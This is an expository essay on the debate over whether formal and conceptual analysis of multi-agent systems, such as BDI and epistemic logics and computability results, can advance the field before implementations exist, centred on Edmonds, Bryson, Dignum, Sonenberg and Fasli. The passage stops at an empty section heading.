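# Whether formal and conceptual analysis of agent systems can advance a field before experiments exist

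## Agents, agent logics, and what analysis without experiments means

In computer science and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions based on a goal and information about its surroundings. Since the late 1980s, researchers have produced a large body of theory about agents, including logics of belief and intention, formal accounts of obligation and mathematical definitions of goal-seeking, much of it before anyone had a program to try it on. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such work advances a field. Some want a formalism to show results before anyone publishes it, while others reply that waiting for working programs would slow research down. A further argument concerns agents so capable or dangerous that the decisive experiment may not be available in time.

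### An agent that buys paper

Suppose an office lets a program buy its printer paper. The program reads the stock level, compares suppliers' prices and places orders. It is an agent because it has information and an aim, and chooses its actions based on both. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the early field, lists four properties that most researchers would expect of an agent: it runs without a person steering each step, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes, and takes the initiative. If the suppliers also use programs to set prices and answer offers, the buyer and sellers form a multi-agent system, meaning several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Two sellers' programs may then undercut each other until they sell at a loss, even though nobody programmed either one to start a price war.

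A specification is a statement of what a system must do, separate from the program that does it. For the paper buyer it could be two lines long:

- Whenever fewer than five boxes are left, order more the same day.
- Never spend more than the month's budget.

An implementation is a running program built to the specification, and many different programs could satisfy the same two lines. Wooldridge and Jennings regard agent theories as specifications in this sense, and they use "architecture" for the step from a specification towards a working system.

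In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson use two results from computability theory: no effective method can find a program for every formal specification, and none can check, for every program, whether it meets its specification. People can still verify particular programs. But even with a finished theory of agents, someone still has to work out how to build one, which is one reason the gap between theory and experiment can last for years.

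### How a logic can describe what a program believes

Agent theorists say that the paper buyer "believes" the stock is low and "intends" to order. These mental terms are shorthand, and the logics do not require the program to have an inner life. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss when the shorthand is worth using. A light switch can be described as an agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current. This description is consistent but useless, because we understand the switch well enough without it. But for a program of many thousands of lines, "it ordered because it believed the stock was low" is shorter than a trace of the code and predicts the next order about as well.

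An agent logic is a formal language with operators such as "believes", "intends" or "ought to", and rules for what follows from what. Ordinary logic is not enough, because it lets us swap two names for the same thing in any true sentence, and Wooldridge and Jennings show that this fails for belief. Suppose Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, but Janine may not know this, so it does not follow that she believes Cronos is the father of Jupiter.

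The usual remedy is possible-worlds semantics, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed for knowledge and belief in 1962. A possible world, in this technical use, is just one complete way things could be with respect to the statements of interest. Take two statements about the paper buyer's latest order: *p*, "the supplier dispatched the paper on Monday", and *q*, "the paper arrives by Friday". There are four combinations of true and false. The agent has received a dispatch notice for Monday and has heard nothing about delivery, so we strike out the two combinations in which *p* is false. Two worlds remain:

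- World 1: *p* is true and *q* is true.
- World 2: *p* is true and *q* is false.

Logicians call these the worlds accessible to the agent. An agent believes a statement if and only if the statement is true in every accessible world, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out in full. Our agent therefore believes *p*. It does not believe *q*, because *q* is false in World 2, and it does not believe not-*q* either, because *q* is true in World 1. Not believing that it will arrive is therefore different from believing that it will not arrive, though people tend to blur the two in everyday speech.

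Beliefs can be false on this account. If the supplier sent the dispatch notice by mistake, the real situation is one of the worlds we ruled out, but the agent still believes *p*. A logic of knowledge also requires that the real world always be among the accessible ones, so whatever an agent knows is true.

With several agents, each gets its own set of accessible worlds, so the logic can express beliefs about beliefs. For example, the seller may know the buyer's budget without knowing whether the buyer knows that the seller knows it. Such statements are a large part of the logic's appeal to designers of negotiating programs.

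A drawback of this semantics is that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, however long the proof. Logicians call this closure under logical consequence, and it follows from the rule for belief. Suppose the agent believes *p* and also believes "if *p*, then *r*", where *r* is "an invoice is on its way". Both statements are true in every accessible world, so *r* is true in every accessible world too, and by the rule the agent believes *r*. The same reasoning covers longer arguments, because anything that follows logically from the agent's beliefs is true in every world where those beliefs are true.

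Suppose the office agent believes the price lists and discount rules of forty suppliers. Those lists and rules logically determine the cheapest combination of orders, so according to the semantics the agent believes the answer before it has calculated anything. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that an agent that believed the standard axioms of arithmetic would also have to believe Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove. Closure, together with the related consequence that the agent believes every logical truth, is known as the problem of logical omniscience. Changing which worlds are accessible doesn't remove the problem, because the derivation above doesn't depend on which worlds those are.

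Every solution gives something up. Hector Levesque separated a small stock of explicit beliefs from the much larger set of implicit beliefs that follow from them. Kurt Konolige dropped possible worlds and defined an agent's beliefs as whatever it can derive from its database with its own inference rules, which may be incomplete. Hintikka offered two replies, and Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both fail. How much the problem matters depends on what the logic is meant to describe. Possible-worlds belief is false of every real program as an account of what the program has worked out, but it seems quite acceptable as an account of what the program's information implies, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

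Belief alone does not make an agent act. The best-known family of theories that add to it is BDI (belief, desire and intention), which includes logics and working programs as well as philosophy. Desires are what the agent would like to be true, and intentions are what it has settled on bringing about. The paper buyer may desire both the lowest price and the fastest delivery. Once it intends to order from the cheaper supplier, it looks for a way to do so, avoids conflicting orders, and tries again if the first attempt fails. These marks of intention come from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took seven of them as requirements for a formal theory, including that an agent need not intend the side effects it expects. Many BDI logics also give desires and intentions a possible-worlds reading, so closure applies to them too.

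### Conceptual analysis, formal analysis and simulation

An analyst can examine the two-line specification for the paper buyer before any program exists. The specification leaves open whether an order counts against the budget on the day the agent places it or on the day the office pays. The choice matters for an order placed on 30 May and invoiced in June, so whoever wrote the specification has to make it. This is conceptual analysis, the testing of definitions and distinctions by argument and by cases. It can use a formal language but does not need one.

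Formal analysis derives consequences, countermodels or impossibility proofs from stated definitions and axioms. A countermodel is a situation in which the premises of a claim hold and its conclusion fails. For example, someone might claim that a good enough program could always obey both lines of the specification. But on a day when four boxes are left, ten euros remain in the budget and the cheapest box costs eighteen, the first line requires an order that the second forbids, so no program can obey both. That day is a countermodel that refutes the claim. It doesn't show how often such days occur, which depends on prices and on how much the office prints.

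One could write a simulation to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes simulation in the narrow sense as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. In agent-based simulation, each individual follows its own local rules, and no overall equation governs the group. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling gave squares of two colours on a chessboard preferences about the colours of their neighbours. When he ran the process for enough rounds, even mild preferences produced a fully segregated board.

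Philosophers dispute whether a simulation is literally an experiment, an extension of mathematical modelling, or a kind of scientific instrument. We can leave that dispute open when asking what theory can do by itself. Someone has to build a model, run it and observe what happens, so a simulation is already an experiment on a model and belongs with experiments rather than theory. Its results apply to a real office only to the extent that the model resembles that office.

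In practice, the three kinds of work often follow one another. *The Use of Logic in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Dignum, Edmonds and Sonenberg, 2004) introduces a paper by Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci on the concept of responsibility. Conte and Paolucci call their analysis preformal and expect it to gain from both formal treatment and simulations. Another paper in the same collection, by Wendelin Reich, uses a logical model to derive social principles that simulations can test.

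### Three reasons why there may be no experiment

"Before experiments exist" can describe three quite different situations, and an argument that is good in one of them may be worthless in another.

Experiments may be missing because the system has not been built yet. For example, somebody may have a theory of how purchasing agents should negotiate before any such agents are running. Dignum and Sonenberg have this case in mind in *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS* (multi-agent systems) when they write that implementing a system, and so getting any result for or against the formal model, can take considerable time. This lack of experiments is temporary, and later experiments can overturn what the theorists concluded in the meantime.

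In other cases, the systems are already running but nobody has tried the theory on them. The obstacle is then effort, habit, or a division of labour between people who prove things and people who program. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems*, describe research that works from an abstract framework towards programs, but also starts from deployed systems and analyses them formally, so that competing designs can be compared in one vocabulary. They also report that Anand Rao, one of the founders of BDI logic, took an implemented system and wrote a formal language, AgentSpeak(L), that abstracts from it. This kind of analysis can be checked against a real system from the start, so a theorist who has access to running systems and ignores them cannot use a lack of experiments as an excuse.

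In the remaining case, the system would be too dangerous to build for a test. A faulty paper buyer wastes some money, but *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, discusses agents in production environments where a failure could cause loss of life or property. It presents formal methods as a way to gain assurance about what such agents will do. Developers can usually try an agent of that kind on a test bench first. The harder case is a system whose dangerous behaviour would appear only at full capability and in the real world, so a test that revealed the behaviour would itself be the accident. Agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general, is mainly concerned with very capable AI of this kind. Researchers can still experiment on weaker systems and simulations, but whether the results carry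 over to the dangerous system is partly a theoretical question.

### What would count as an advance

Whether analysis "moves a field forward" depends on what counts as progress. Four things seem to count, and theorists can in principle achieve the first three before any program runs.

Removing an error is the plainest kind of advance. Dignum and Sonenberg hold that one can point out fallacies in a model at the conceptual level, much as engineers check requirements before the system is complete. The clash between the stock rule and the budget rule is a small example. Repairing a definition that nobody was going to use achieves very little, so removing an error counts only if somebody held the mistaken claim or was about to build on it. Others must also be able to check the refutation.

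Analysis may also discover a problem, which Dignum and Sonenberg count among the legitimate contributions of a formal paper. Some problems arise from agents themselves, so any designer will run into them in any notation, while others arise only from the notation. Logical omniscience, where an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, is mostly a problem of notation, since programmers don't have to prevent it in the agents they build. Still, it made people think harder about reasoning with limited time and memory.

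Formal analysis can also supply a concept. Frank Dignum recalls a database that became unusable as soon as its contents broke one of its own rules. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gave him the notions of a violation and of a less than ideal state, from which the system could be given a way to recover. He concedes that ordinary first-order logic could have expressed the same facts, but he would not have got these notions from it. A concept passes this test when people use it to do something they were not doing before, which is a stricter standard than being expressible.

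The last kind of advance is a design that later works. It is the most convincing kind but the hardest to attribute correctly, because a program can be named after a theory and take almost nothing from it. To judge the theory's contribution, one would want to know which feature of the program came from which part of the theory, and whether programmers who didn't use the theory arrived at the same feature anyway.

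This yardstick is a little more generous than the one Edmonds uses in *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*. His complaint at a 2002 workshop about logic papers without results began the best-documented quarrel on the subject. He would judge a formalism either as pure mathematics, by its theorems and proofs, or as applied mathematics, by the problems it solves. That can leave out a new concept or a newly noticed problem. Neither standard gives a new logic credit merely for being able to express some idea, since general-purpose logics that can express it nearly always exist already. Inspiring people isn't enough by itself either, because a bad theory can do that as well as a good one.

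## The case that a formalism needs results before it is published

In 2002, at a workshop called RASTA (Regulated Agent-Based Social Systems: Theory and Applications), Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University attacked what he saw as "empty formal logic papers without any results". These papers introduced a logic to express some idea about agents, or extended an existing logic to cover a few more cases, but drew no substantial inferences from it and did not apply it to anything. Edmonds compared this to describing a simulation program and explaining every design decision without ever running it. He argued that nobody would accept a simulation paper like that, and that the same standard should apply to papers on logic.

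As Dignum and colleagues recall, Rosaria Conte answered that logic was an attempt to build a social theory the field badly needed, and others said that it had been useful in their own work. Edmonds then wrote up his side as *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*, which calls for papers to be rejected as premature if they present a logic that nobody has yet used for anything. He still likes that logic can handle qualitative information, and he approves of SDML, an agent modelling language that uses logic to apply large sets of interdependent rules consistently.

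### Why expressive power is a weak recommendation

Authors often recommended a new logic by showing that it could express some notion, such as an obligation or a joint intention. Edmonds thinks this shows very little, because general-purpose systems can already express whatever any formal system can. Early in the twentieth century, Whitehead and Russell formalised set theory and a good part of mathematics in predicate logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". Predicate logic can therefore express anything that logicians can embed in set theory.

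The belief operator is an easy example. An agent logic has a special symbol for "the paper buyer believes *p*". Predicate logic can do without the symbol by talking about the possible worlds directly:

- For every world *w*, if *w* is accessible to the paper buyer, then *p* is true in *w*.

The two versions are true in exactly the same circumstances.

The reason for inventing another notation must then be convenience. A Turing machine, the bare theoretical computer of computability theory, can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but people don't write office software for it. Every formal system makes some things easy to build and others awkward, and we can't learn which from a list of what it can express. For this reason, Edmonds had already argued in *The purpose and place of formal systems in the development of science* (2000) that a new system needs a practical justification. Somebody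 has to use the system to provide that justification.

This argument is convincing, but it doesn't require a running program. A proof that takes two lines in the new logic and three pages in the old one would also be evidence that the new logic is more convenient.

### Abstraction from intuition

General theories have to leave things out, and Edmonds distinguishes ways of doing so by their drawbacks. A researcher can study many cases and keep only what they have in common, at the risk of losing an important detail. A researcher can also build a method that adapts to each case, which takes more computation. Or the researcher can fix the structure in advance, from intuition, and ignore whatever doesn't fit. Edmonds calls this last approach a priori abstraction. He thinks many agent logics are made this way, and that the approach sacrifices relevance.

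Edmonds describes a cycle, familiar from philosophy, in which a principle gradually loses its particulars. Suppose someone proposes that an agent ought to do whatever it has promised. A critic points to a supplier whose warehouse burned down after it promised to deliver paper, so the principle gets an exception for the impossible. Another critic points to a buyer who has released the supplier from its promise, so it gets a second exception. After enough rounds, the principle is that agents ought to keep their promises unless something cancels or overrides them. No counterexample can refute this, but a programmer can't use it either, because it doesn't specify what cancels or overrides a promise. Edmonds says that the "ghosts" of the original concepts survive as labels in such principles, so the principles still seem to be about real agents. He claims that attempts to put the particulars back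 prove unworkable, but he doesn't describe any.

His more specific complaints are easier to check. One is that most of the logics on offer left out arithmetic, presumably because a logic with arithmetic can't have a complete proof system, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. But the paper buyer's specification refers to five boxes and a monthly budget, and almost every real multi-agent system uses numbers somewhere. Giving up arithmetic to keep completeness changes the problem to suit the logic, since nobody was going to prove everything about such a system anyway.

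Edmonds also complains that almost all logics of goals and actions, including the BDI logics, lack an explicit temporal element. A logic without time can't sensibly represent the connection between wanting to go for a walk tomorrow and cancelling tomorrow's meeting today. But the complaint is wrong about the BDI logics. Cohen and Levesque's theory treats a possible world as a sequence of events, and Rao and Georgeff built their BDI logic on a logic of branching time. The complaint is fair only against simpler logics of obligation and belief that leave time out.

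Edmonds recommends that researchers go beyond individual cases to theories of intermediate generality, and points out that physicists developed useful theories long before anyone looked for a theory of everything. He guesses that multi-agent systems will resemble the subject matter of biology more than that of physics, with hundreds of "species" that people have to describe one at a time. If so, general axioms for agents are premature, but if agents share more structure than he expects, his advice would delay its discovery. In 2002 there was little evidence either way.

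### Habits borrowed from established sciences

A theoretical physicist can publish a new consequence of an accepted theory without being expected to include an experiment. Edmonds explains this with Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. In normal science, researchers share a proven framework, so they can take its language and assumptions for granted. In a revolutionary period, researchers dispute the framework itself and judge contributions by their results.

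Edmonds holds that agent research had no validated framework or proven methods. Yet some authors wrote as if simple logics of obligation and knowledge were established and only the details remained to be settled. He thinks they copied the style of the successful sciences without having a framework and methods that worked.

This seems right about the field in 2002, but it doesn't obviously justify stricter reviewing. Edmonds himself says that a field also takes in many ideas from outside during revolutionary periods, and his 2000 paper suggests that tolerance of revolutionary ideas may be part of why successful sciences succeed. He wants to encourage the greatest possible variety of formal systems, but to accept each one only after it has helped in at least one real case. Someone with a real case has to hear about a formalism before trying it, so the formalism needs to circulate before it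 can meet that requirement.

His strongest argument for strictness is that people who attend a workshop see more ideas than they can follow up, and they need help choosing. Every author has good reasons for the design, so those reasons don't help a reader pick one paper over another, but a result might help them choose.

Defenders of logic at RASTA said that its precision aids communication. Edmonds agrees that logic is precise, but he doubts that most of the RASTA audience could read the formulas fluently. This left the evaluation to a small group who already liked the approach, though he is sure nobody intended that. He calls the value of logic for communication an empirical matter, but his own evidence is his impression of a single audience.

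### The objection that useless formalisms become useful

Edmonds expects logicians and mathematicians to reply that many formal systems would have failed his test but later turned out to be immensely useful, so his rule might have suppressed them. *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful* doesn't dispute the history and gives four answers to the objection.

- Earlier researchers had few formal systems to choose from. Today there are so many, including the general ones, that each unproven addition makes it harder to find the good ones.
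- Purely conceptual systems have a proper home in philosophy and pure mathematics. Someone who presents one to agent researchers implies that it is relevant to them, and should show that it is.
- Even pure mathematicians ask for more than correctness. Once the examiners of a doctoral thesis are satisfied that the proofs are sound, they discuss how important and general the results are.
- Applying a formal theory used to be so expensive that people had to select theories on a priori grounds and wait to see which proved useful. With cheap computing, they can try a formalism on relevant cases fairly easily.

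The case depends heavily on the answer about computing, which explains why a rule that would have been harmful in 1900 might be sensible now. That answer holds best for problems small enough to run on a desktop machine. *Slides for talk and draft paper on: Modelling Purposes* (2017), a page of Edmonds's blog, includes a series of posts about bad habits in simulation. In one of them he writes that effective validation takes a lot of data and resources and is far from easy. He means checking a simulation against a real society, which is harder than showing that a logic helped with one design, but a theory of how agents behave in a society eventually needs that harder check. Dignum and Sonenberg base their reply to him partly on the time that implementations take.

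Sending conceptual work to philosophy and mathematics also has a drawback, because a useful formalism may go unnoticed there. Dignum's database suggests that the arrangement can work. Deontic logic came out of philosophy, and Dignum took it up when he needed to represent broken rules. In *Comments on "A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS"*, his short response to Dignum and Sonenberg, Edmonds praises this way of working, in which a researcher knows many formal systems and uses one when a difficult problem comes up. But this is one success, and nobody knows how many designers had a similar problem and never came across the logic that would have helped.

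### What Edmonds would accept

Edmonds does not demand a program from everyone, but says in the same response that a purely formal paper should demonstrate its generality, its potential relevance and its inferential power, meaning that one can derive something substantial from it. A paper that defined "obligation" for purchasing agents, listed some axioms and showed that they fit two examples would fail this standard. If the author also proved that every agent obeying the axioms must eventually break one of two common kinds of contract, the paper would have a result, even if nobody had built such an agent.

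His 2002 recommendations are stricter for papers that promise practical help. A paper that offers a formalism for designing multi-agent systems should show that someone can design a working system with it. A paper that offers one for understanding such systems should use it to make a successful prediction or credibly explain something that happens in them.

Edmonds's slogan is stricter than his three criteria. Dignum and Sonenberg had proposed "No experimentation without explanation", because simulations can also produce results that nobody understands. Edmonds agreed, added the converse, "No published explanation without experimentation", and said that work needs both before it deserves a public forum. Taken literally, his slogan would exclude a paper that contained only an important theorem. But he also writes that he would not be complaining if the empty papers had met his criteria, so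 the criteria are a better guide to what he wants.

How much the rule would restrict people also depends on what counts as publication. In his 2017 posts, Edmonds holds simulation papers to the same standard and tells modellers with few or no results that they should usually wait. But he also complains about colleagues who keep a model to themselves until it is perfect. He would like them to release raw ideas early as discussion papers and save journals for mature work, and he considers a workshop paper a good place for a model that is still developing. RASTA was a workshop, so by this later standard some of the papers he attacked there may have been in the right place, provided they weren't presented as finished work.

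### The argument from computability

Two years after the workshop, Edmonds and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, supported the case for experiments with mathematics. At AAMAS 2004, a large agents conference in New York, they argued that formal methods are not enough to get a designer from a specification to a reliable system. They based this on the two results mentioned earlier, about finding a program that meets a specification and checking whether a program meets one.

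Both proofs in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* start from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If we number all programs and all inputs and consider only the first *n* of each, the answers fit in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, with a 1 where the program stops and a 0 where it runs forever. Because the table is finite, a program that looks up the correct answers must exist, even if nobody knows what they are.

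Any formal language that can express basic arithmetic can also state the specification "give the correct answer for every program and input numbered up to *n*". Suppose, then, that we had a translator that turns any specification into a program that meets it, whenever there is one. We could use it to find out whether program 7 stops on input 12:

1. Take the larger of the two numbers, 12, and write down the specification for the 12-by-12 table.
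2. Give the specification to the translator, which returns a program that meets it.
3. Run this program on the pair (7, 12) and read off the answer.

The same steps would work for any program and any input, so the translator would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such translator exists.

The proof about checking is similar. A 12-by-12 table has 144 cells, so there are 2<sup>144</sup> ways to fill it with zeros and ones, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. Nobody could go through them all in practice, but the proof only requires that the number be finite. If we had a general checker, we could generate the tables one by one, run the checker on each and stop at the one that passes. We could again read off from that table whether program 7 stops on input 12, so a general checker can't exist either.

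Edmonds and Bryson also wanted to show that very simple agents can be this hard to analyse. In their GASP systems (Giving Agent System with Plans), each agent has a fixed list of plans and a store that holds a whole number. Every store goes up by one at each time step. An agent can give units to other agents, and it chooses its next plan by testing whether some agent's store is zero. These agents can imitate a register machine, a simple kind of computer that adds one to or subtracts one from numbered registers. One agent stands for each register. If the register should go up, the agent gives nothing away. If it should stay the same, the agent gives one unit to a spare agent, and if it should go down, it gives two. Register machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so GASP systems can too.

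### How far the computability result reaches

The theorems rule out a single procedure that works in every case, but developers don't need one, because they can write programs that are easy to verify. For example, the developer of the paper buyer could send every payment through one small routine that refuses any amount above the month's remaining budget. A proof that this routine works, and that no payment can bypass it, would show that the program follows the budget rule, however complicated the rest of it is.

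Limiting the size of a system also changes the problem, because the proof about GASP systems relies on stores that can grow forever. If no store could exceed 99, the system would have a finite number of states, and a program could in principle check them all. Ten agents would already give 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of store values, so the check might still be infeasible, but only because it would take too much computation. Edmonds and Bryson themselves say that writing a specification and then implementing it works well in situations that are relatively simple, static and open to analysis.

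In *Logic* (2014), a thread on a mailing list about system safety, Martyn Thomas wrote that he had seen engineers at Siemens Transportation carry out formal proofs on safety-critical metro systems. Another participant replied that formal methods are not in large-scale use just because a few specialists apply them on a large project. These are only recollections, but the proofs Thomas described are of the kind that the theorems leave possible.

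The limits of computability apply to experiments as well as proofs. Watching a program run for a week doesn't show that it will run forever. Edmonds and Bryson therefore propose making more limited claims. Programmers would publish reusable code with testable hypotheses about its behaviour, and record the range of settings and the number of runs for each test. Someone reusing a search algorithm could then see which kinds of problem it had performed well on, and how often. This would be useful, but it gives no guarantee outside the tested range.

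Edmonds and Bryson's practical argument is stronger than their mathematical one and does not depend on the theorems. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users need. When an office installs a system to detect fraud, fraudsters change their methods in response, which may make the specification out of date. Systems written by different programmers also interact in ways that none of them planned. Developers therefore have to watch what happens and adapt. Edmonds and Bryson cite the adage that programming is 10 per cent design and implementation and 90 per cent debugging.

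The paper is also weak support for a general rule that experiments must come first. Edmonds and Bryson proved their theorems without running any agents, and no number of runs could have established them. They expected the limits to be known already, but found no list of them when they searched the literature on formal methods. Their proofs fail Edmonds's slogan but meet his criteria for formal work, because they are general, matter to designers and lead to a substantial conclusion.

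A reader can correct the paper in the same way. Edmonds and Bryson say that for any set that contains some but not all GASP systems, no procedure can decide whether a given system belongs to it. This is too broad, because anyone can decide whether a system has exactly three agents by counting them. Rice's theorem, which they cite, applies to what a program computes, not to how it is built.

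## The case that waiting for implementations slows research

Frank Dignum of Utrecht University at first didn't want to answer Edmonds. He thought that if Edmonds won the argument, logicians would keep writing the same papers but send them where people who build simulations would never see them, and that if Edmonds lost, the field might alienate a valuable critic. Dignum and Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne eventually replied with a dialogue. They agree that many logic papers aren't worth reading, but they reject the rule that a formalism should wait for an implementation.

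### The argument from delay

Dignum and Sonenberg make their main argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Implementing a formal model can take a long time, and until someone has done it, there is no experimental result for or against the model.
2. In the meantime, people can find some of the model's fallacies by discussing its concepts.
3. People can only discuss a model they have seen.
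4. So a rule that holds the model back until somebody implements it delays corrections that people could already have made.

They don't state the third step, but the argument needs it because Edmonds doesn't object to analysis itself. In the response, Edmonds treats what researchers do "behind closed doors" as their own affair. An author can show an unpublished draft to a few colleagues, who may find the mistake. The rule therefore delays the correction only of mistakes that colleagues would miss and strangers would catch. There may be quite a few of these, since colleagues often share the author's training and assumptions. But strangers can catch them only if they can read the formulas, and Edmonds doubted that most of the RASTA audience could.

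Dignum and Sonenberg conclude only that waiting would "sometimes" impede progress, and they have in mind models that are hard to implement. They even agree with Edmonds that logical formalisms seem premature for social scientists who simulate large groups of people, because the simulated agents have to learn and adapt. They expect logic to be most useful for systems designed for a specific task, such as managing business transactions. Rather than set a general rule, they would have authors say which kinds of system their ideas apply to and why the work matters.

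### Theory and practice in parallel

Dignum and Sonenberg point out that in physics and chemistry, theoretical and practical work develop side by side. Sometimes experimenters are ahead, and sometimes a theory prompts people to try something new. They therefore argue that logicians shouldn't wait until they can ground everything in practice, nor should experimenters wait for a complete theory to test.

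They also think that if a field only refined its programs, programmers would add emotions or obligations to their agents in an increasingly ad hoc way, and later researchers would have nothing to study except the programs' runs. This is a good reason to write down the ideas behind a program, but a weaker reason to publish ideas that have not been implemented.

Their slogan, "No experimentation without explanation", adapts an older one by Yoav Shoham, "No notation without exploitation". They were applying Edmonds's complaint to simulation. Suppose a simulated market for paper ends in a price war in eight runs out of ten. This could be a discovery about competition, or a direct result of the modeller's decision to have every seller undercut the cheapest rival by one per cent. Until someone works out which it is, the simulation is premature too. However, the slogan only sets a standard for experimenters.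 It doesn't excuse a logician who has no results, so Edmonds could agree with it, as he did, without giving up any of his argument.

### Why there are so many rival formalisms

Edmonds complained that the field had more formal systems than anyone could sort through. Maria Fasli, a researcher on agent logics, explains why there are so many and defends having them in *Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?* (2004). She says that theorists have to make two choices on which there is no agreement. The first is which attitudes an agent has. Theories describe its information as knowledge or belief, its motives as desires, goals, wishes or preferences, and what it has settled on as intentions, persistent goals or commitments. Taking one item from each group gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations. The second choice is which logic to use, and Fasli lists five broad kinds, which brings the total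 to 120.

She concedes that there may be too many theories, but doubts that this holds the field back. Some may be complementary, and researchers can only notice this and merge them if they have access to one another's work. For example, her own paper combines roles, obligations, commitments and preferences, which other researchers had studied in separate logics, in one BDI framework. She acknowledges that Edmonds's criteria would have excluded the paper.

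The defence works best when someone merges the theories. If 120 theories stay separate, each new one mostly gives researchers more to read. Fasli herself wants people to try different approaches methodically, not just let them accumulate.

Her framework also shows how a reader can correct a model without a program. In her example, John is a doctoral student who plays football on Sundays. His supervisor asks him on a Friday to finish a paper by Monday, so he lets the team down. Fasli calls an agent reliable if it keeps a commitment until it has fulfilled it or no longer believes that it can. She also has a rule about preferences. Her text says that an agent that prefers one thing to another does not believe it can have both at the same time. But the formula leaves out "at the same time", and in plain English it reads:

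- If an agent prefers *p* to *q*, it believes that *p* is possible and does not believe that *q* is possible.

Taken literally, the formula implies that someone who prefers coffee to tea doesn't believe they could ever have tea. Combining it with the definition of reliability has worse consequences. Suppose that on another Sunday John has no paper to write but would rather stay in bed than play. The formula implies that he doesn't believe he can play, so the definition no longer requires him to keep his commitment. An agent can therefore count as reliable even if it breaks any promise as soon as it prefers to do something else.

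Putting the missing words back into the formula fixes the mistake. Someone can find both the mistake and the fix on paper in about an hour, which supports the second step of Dignum and Sonenberg's argument. A programmer who built the agents would probably also have noticed the mistake when the agents started abandoning their teams, but that would have taken longer.

This method can't answer some other questions about the framework. A team in Fasli's system can be lenient or harsh towards members who break their commitments, and we can't learn which teams last longer through discussion. Fasli says that when and why agents join forces won't be settled "by writing down axioms and theorems", and she looks to simulation for help.

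### A small cost model

Whether analysis should come first depends partly on how long it takes. We can make this more precise with a small model that uses invented numbers. Suppose analysing a proposal takes time *a*, implementing one takes time *c*, and a share *f* of proposals have a flaw that analysis can detect and that would make the implementation worthless.

A group that builds every proposal spends *c* on each. A group that analyses proposals first spends *a* on each, rejects a fraction *f*, and builds the rest, so it spends an average of *a* + (1 − *f*)*c* per proposal. This is less than *c* exactly when *a* < *fc*.

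If analysis takes one month and *f* is 0.4, analysing first pays only if an implementation takes more than 2.5 months. For ten proposals, the totals are:

| Time to implement one proposal | Build all ten | Analyse all ten, then build six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 22 months |
| 2.5 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 6 months | 60 months | 46 months |
| 12 months | 120 months | 82 months |

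The model can also represent parallel work, in which one person analyses each proposal while another starts building it, and both stop if the analyst finds a fatal flaw at the end of the first month. With six-month implementations, this takes 50 months of work: 10 on analysis, 36 on building the six proposals that pass and 4 on building the ones that are abandoned. That is four months more work than analysing first, but each sound proposal is finished a month earlier. So Dignum and Sonenberg's preference for parallel work is reasonable if time matters more than effort.

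Nobody knows the value of *f* for agent theories. For ordinary software, the research summary *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews catch between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60. If two thirds of proposals had a fatal flaw and analysts caught 60 per cent of those, *f* would be 0.4. But mistakes are easier to recognise in a program than in a theory of intention, so *f* could be much lower.

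The model assumes that analysts never reject a sound idea. If they wrongly rejected one proposal in ten, and each lost idea would have been worth twelve months of work beyond the time needed to implement it, the average loss would be 1.2 months per proposal. With six-month implementations, this would reduce the saving from analysing first from 1.4 months per proposal to 0.2. Wrong rejections are most likely for unusual ideas, which may also be the most valuable.

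Flaws that only a test can reveal don't change the break-even point, because both groups have to build the system to find them. But an idea that passes the analysis can still fail because of such flaws.

The model also leaves out readers' time. If fifty people each spend three hours on a published paper, that adds 150 hours, or about a month of work. This would double the time counted for analysis in the example and raise the break-even point to five months. The readers may also get something else out of the paper.

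### Does a theory resemble a list of requirements?

Dignum and Sonenberg compare the early discussion of a theory to engineers checking requirements. Fasli similarly treats a formal model as the requirements for a simulation, and expects people to go back and forth between the two several times.

The comparison holds for contradictions. An analyst can find a clash between two axioms without an implementation, as with the paper buyer's stock and budget rules. The comparison is less helpful for judging whether the requirements are right. The engineer can ask the office manager if running out of paper is worse than overspending, but someone with a general theory of obligation has no customer to ask and often has only intuitions about examples.

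Edmonds's case is also stronger because nobody was waiting to build many of the agent logics, whereas engineers check requirements early because somebody is about to spend money on building the system. A flaw in a theory that nobody will implement wastes no programming time. If *b* is the chance that somebody would build the proposal, analysis saves effort only when *a* < *bfc*. If only one proposal in ten would ever be built, the implementation in our example has to take more than 25 months before the analysis saves time. Early criticism also saves people from wasting time extending a flawed theory on paper, but much of that time is wasted because someone published the theory in the first place.

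### Do late mistakes really cost more?

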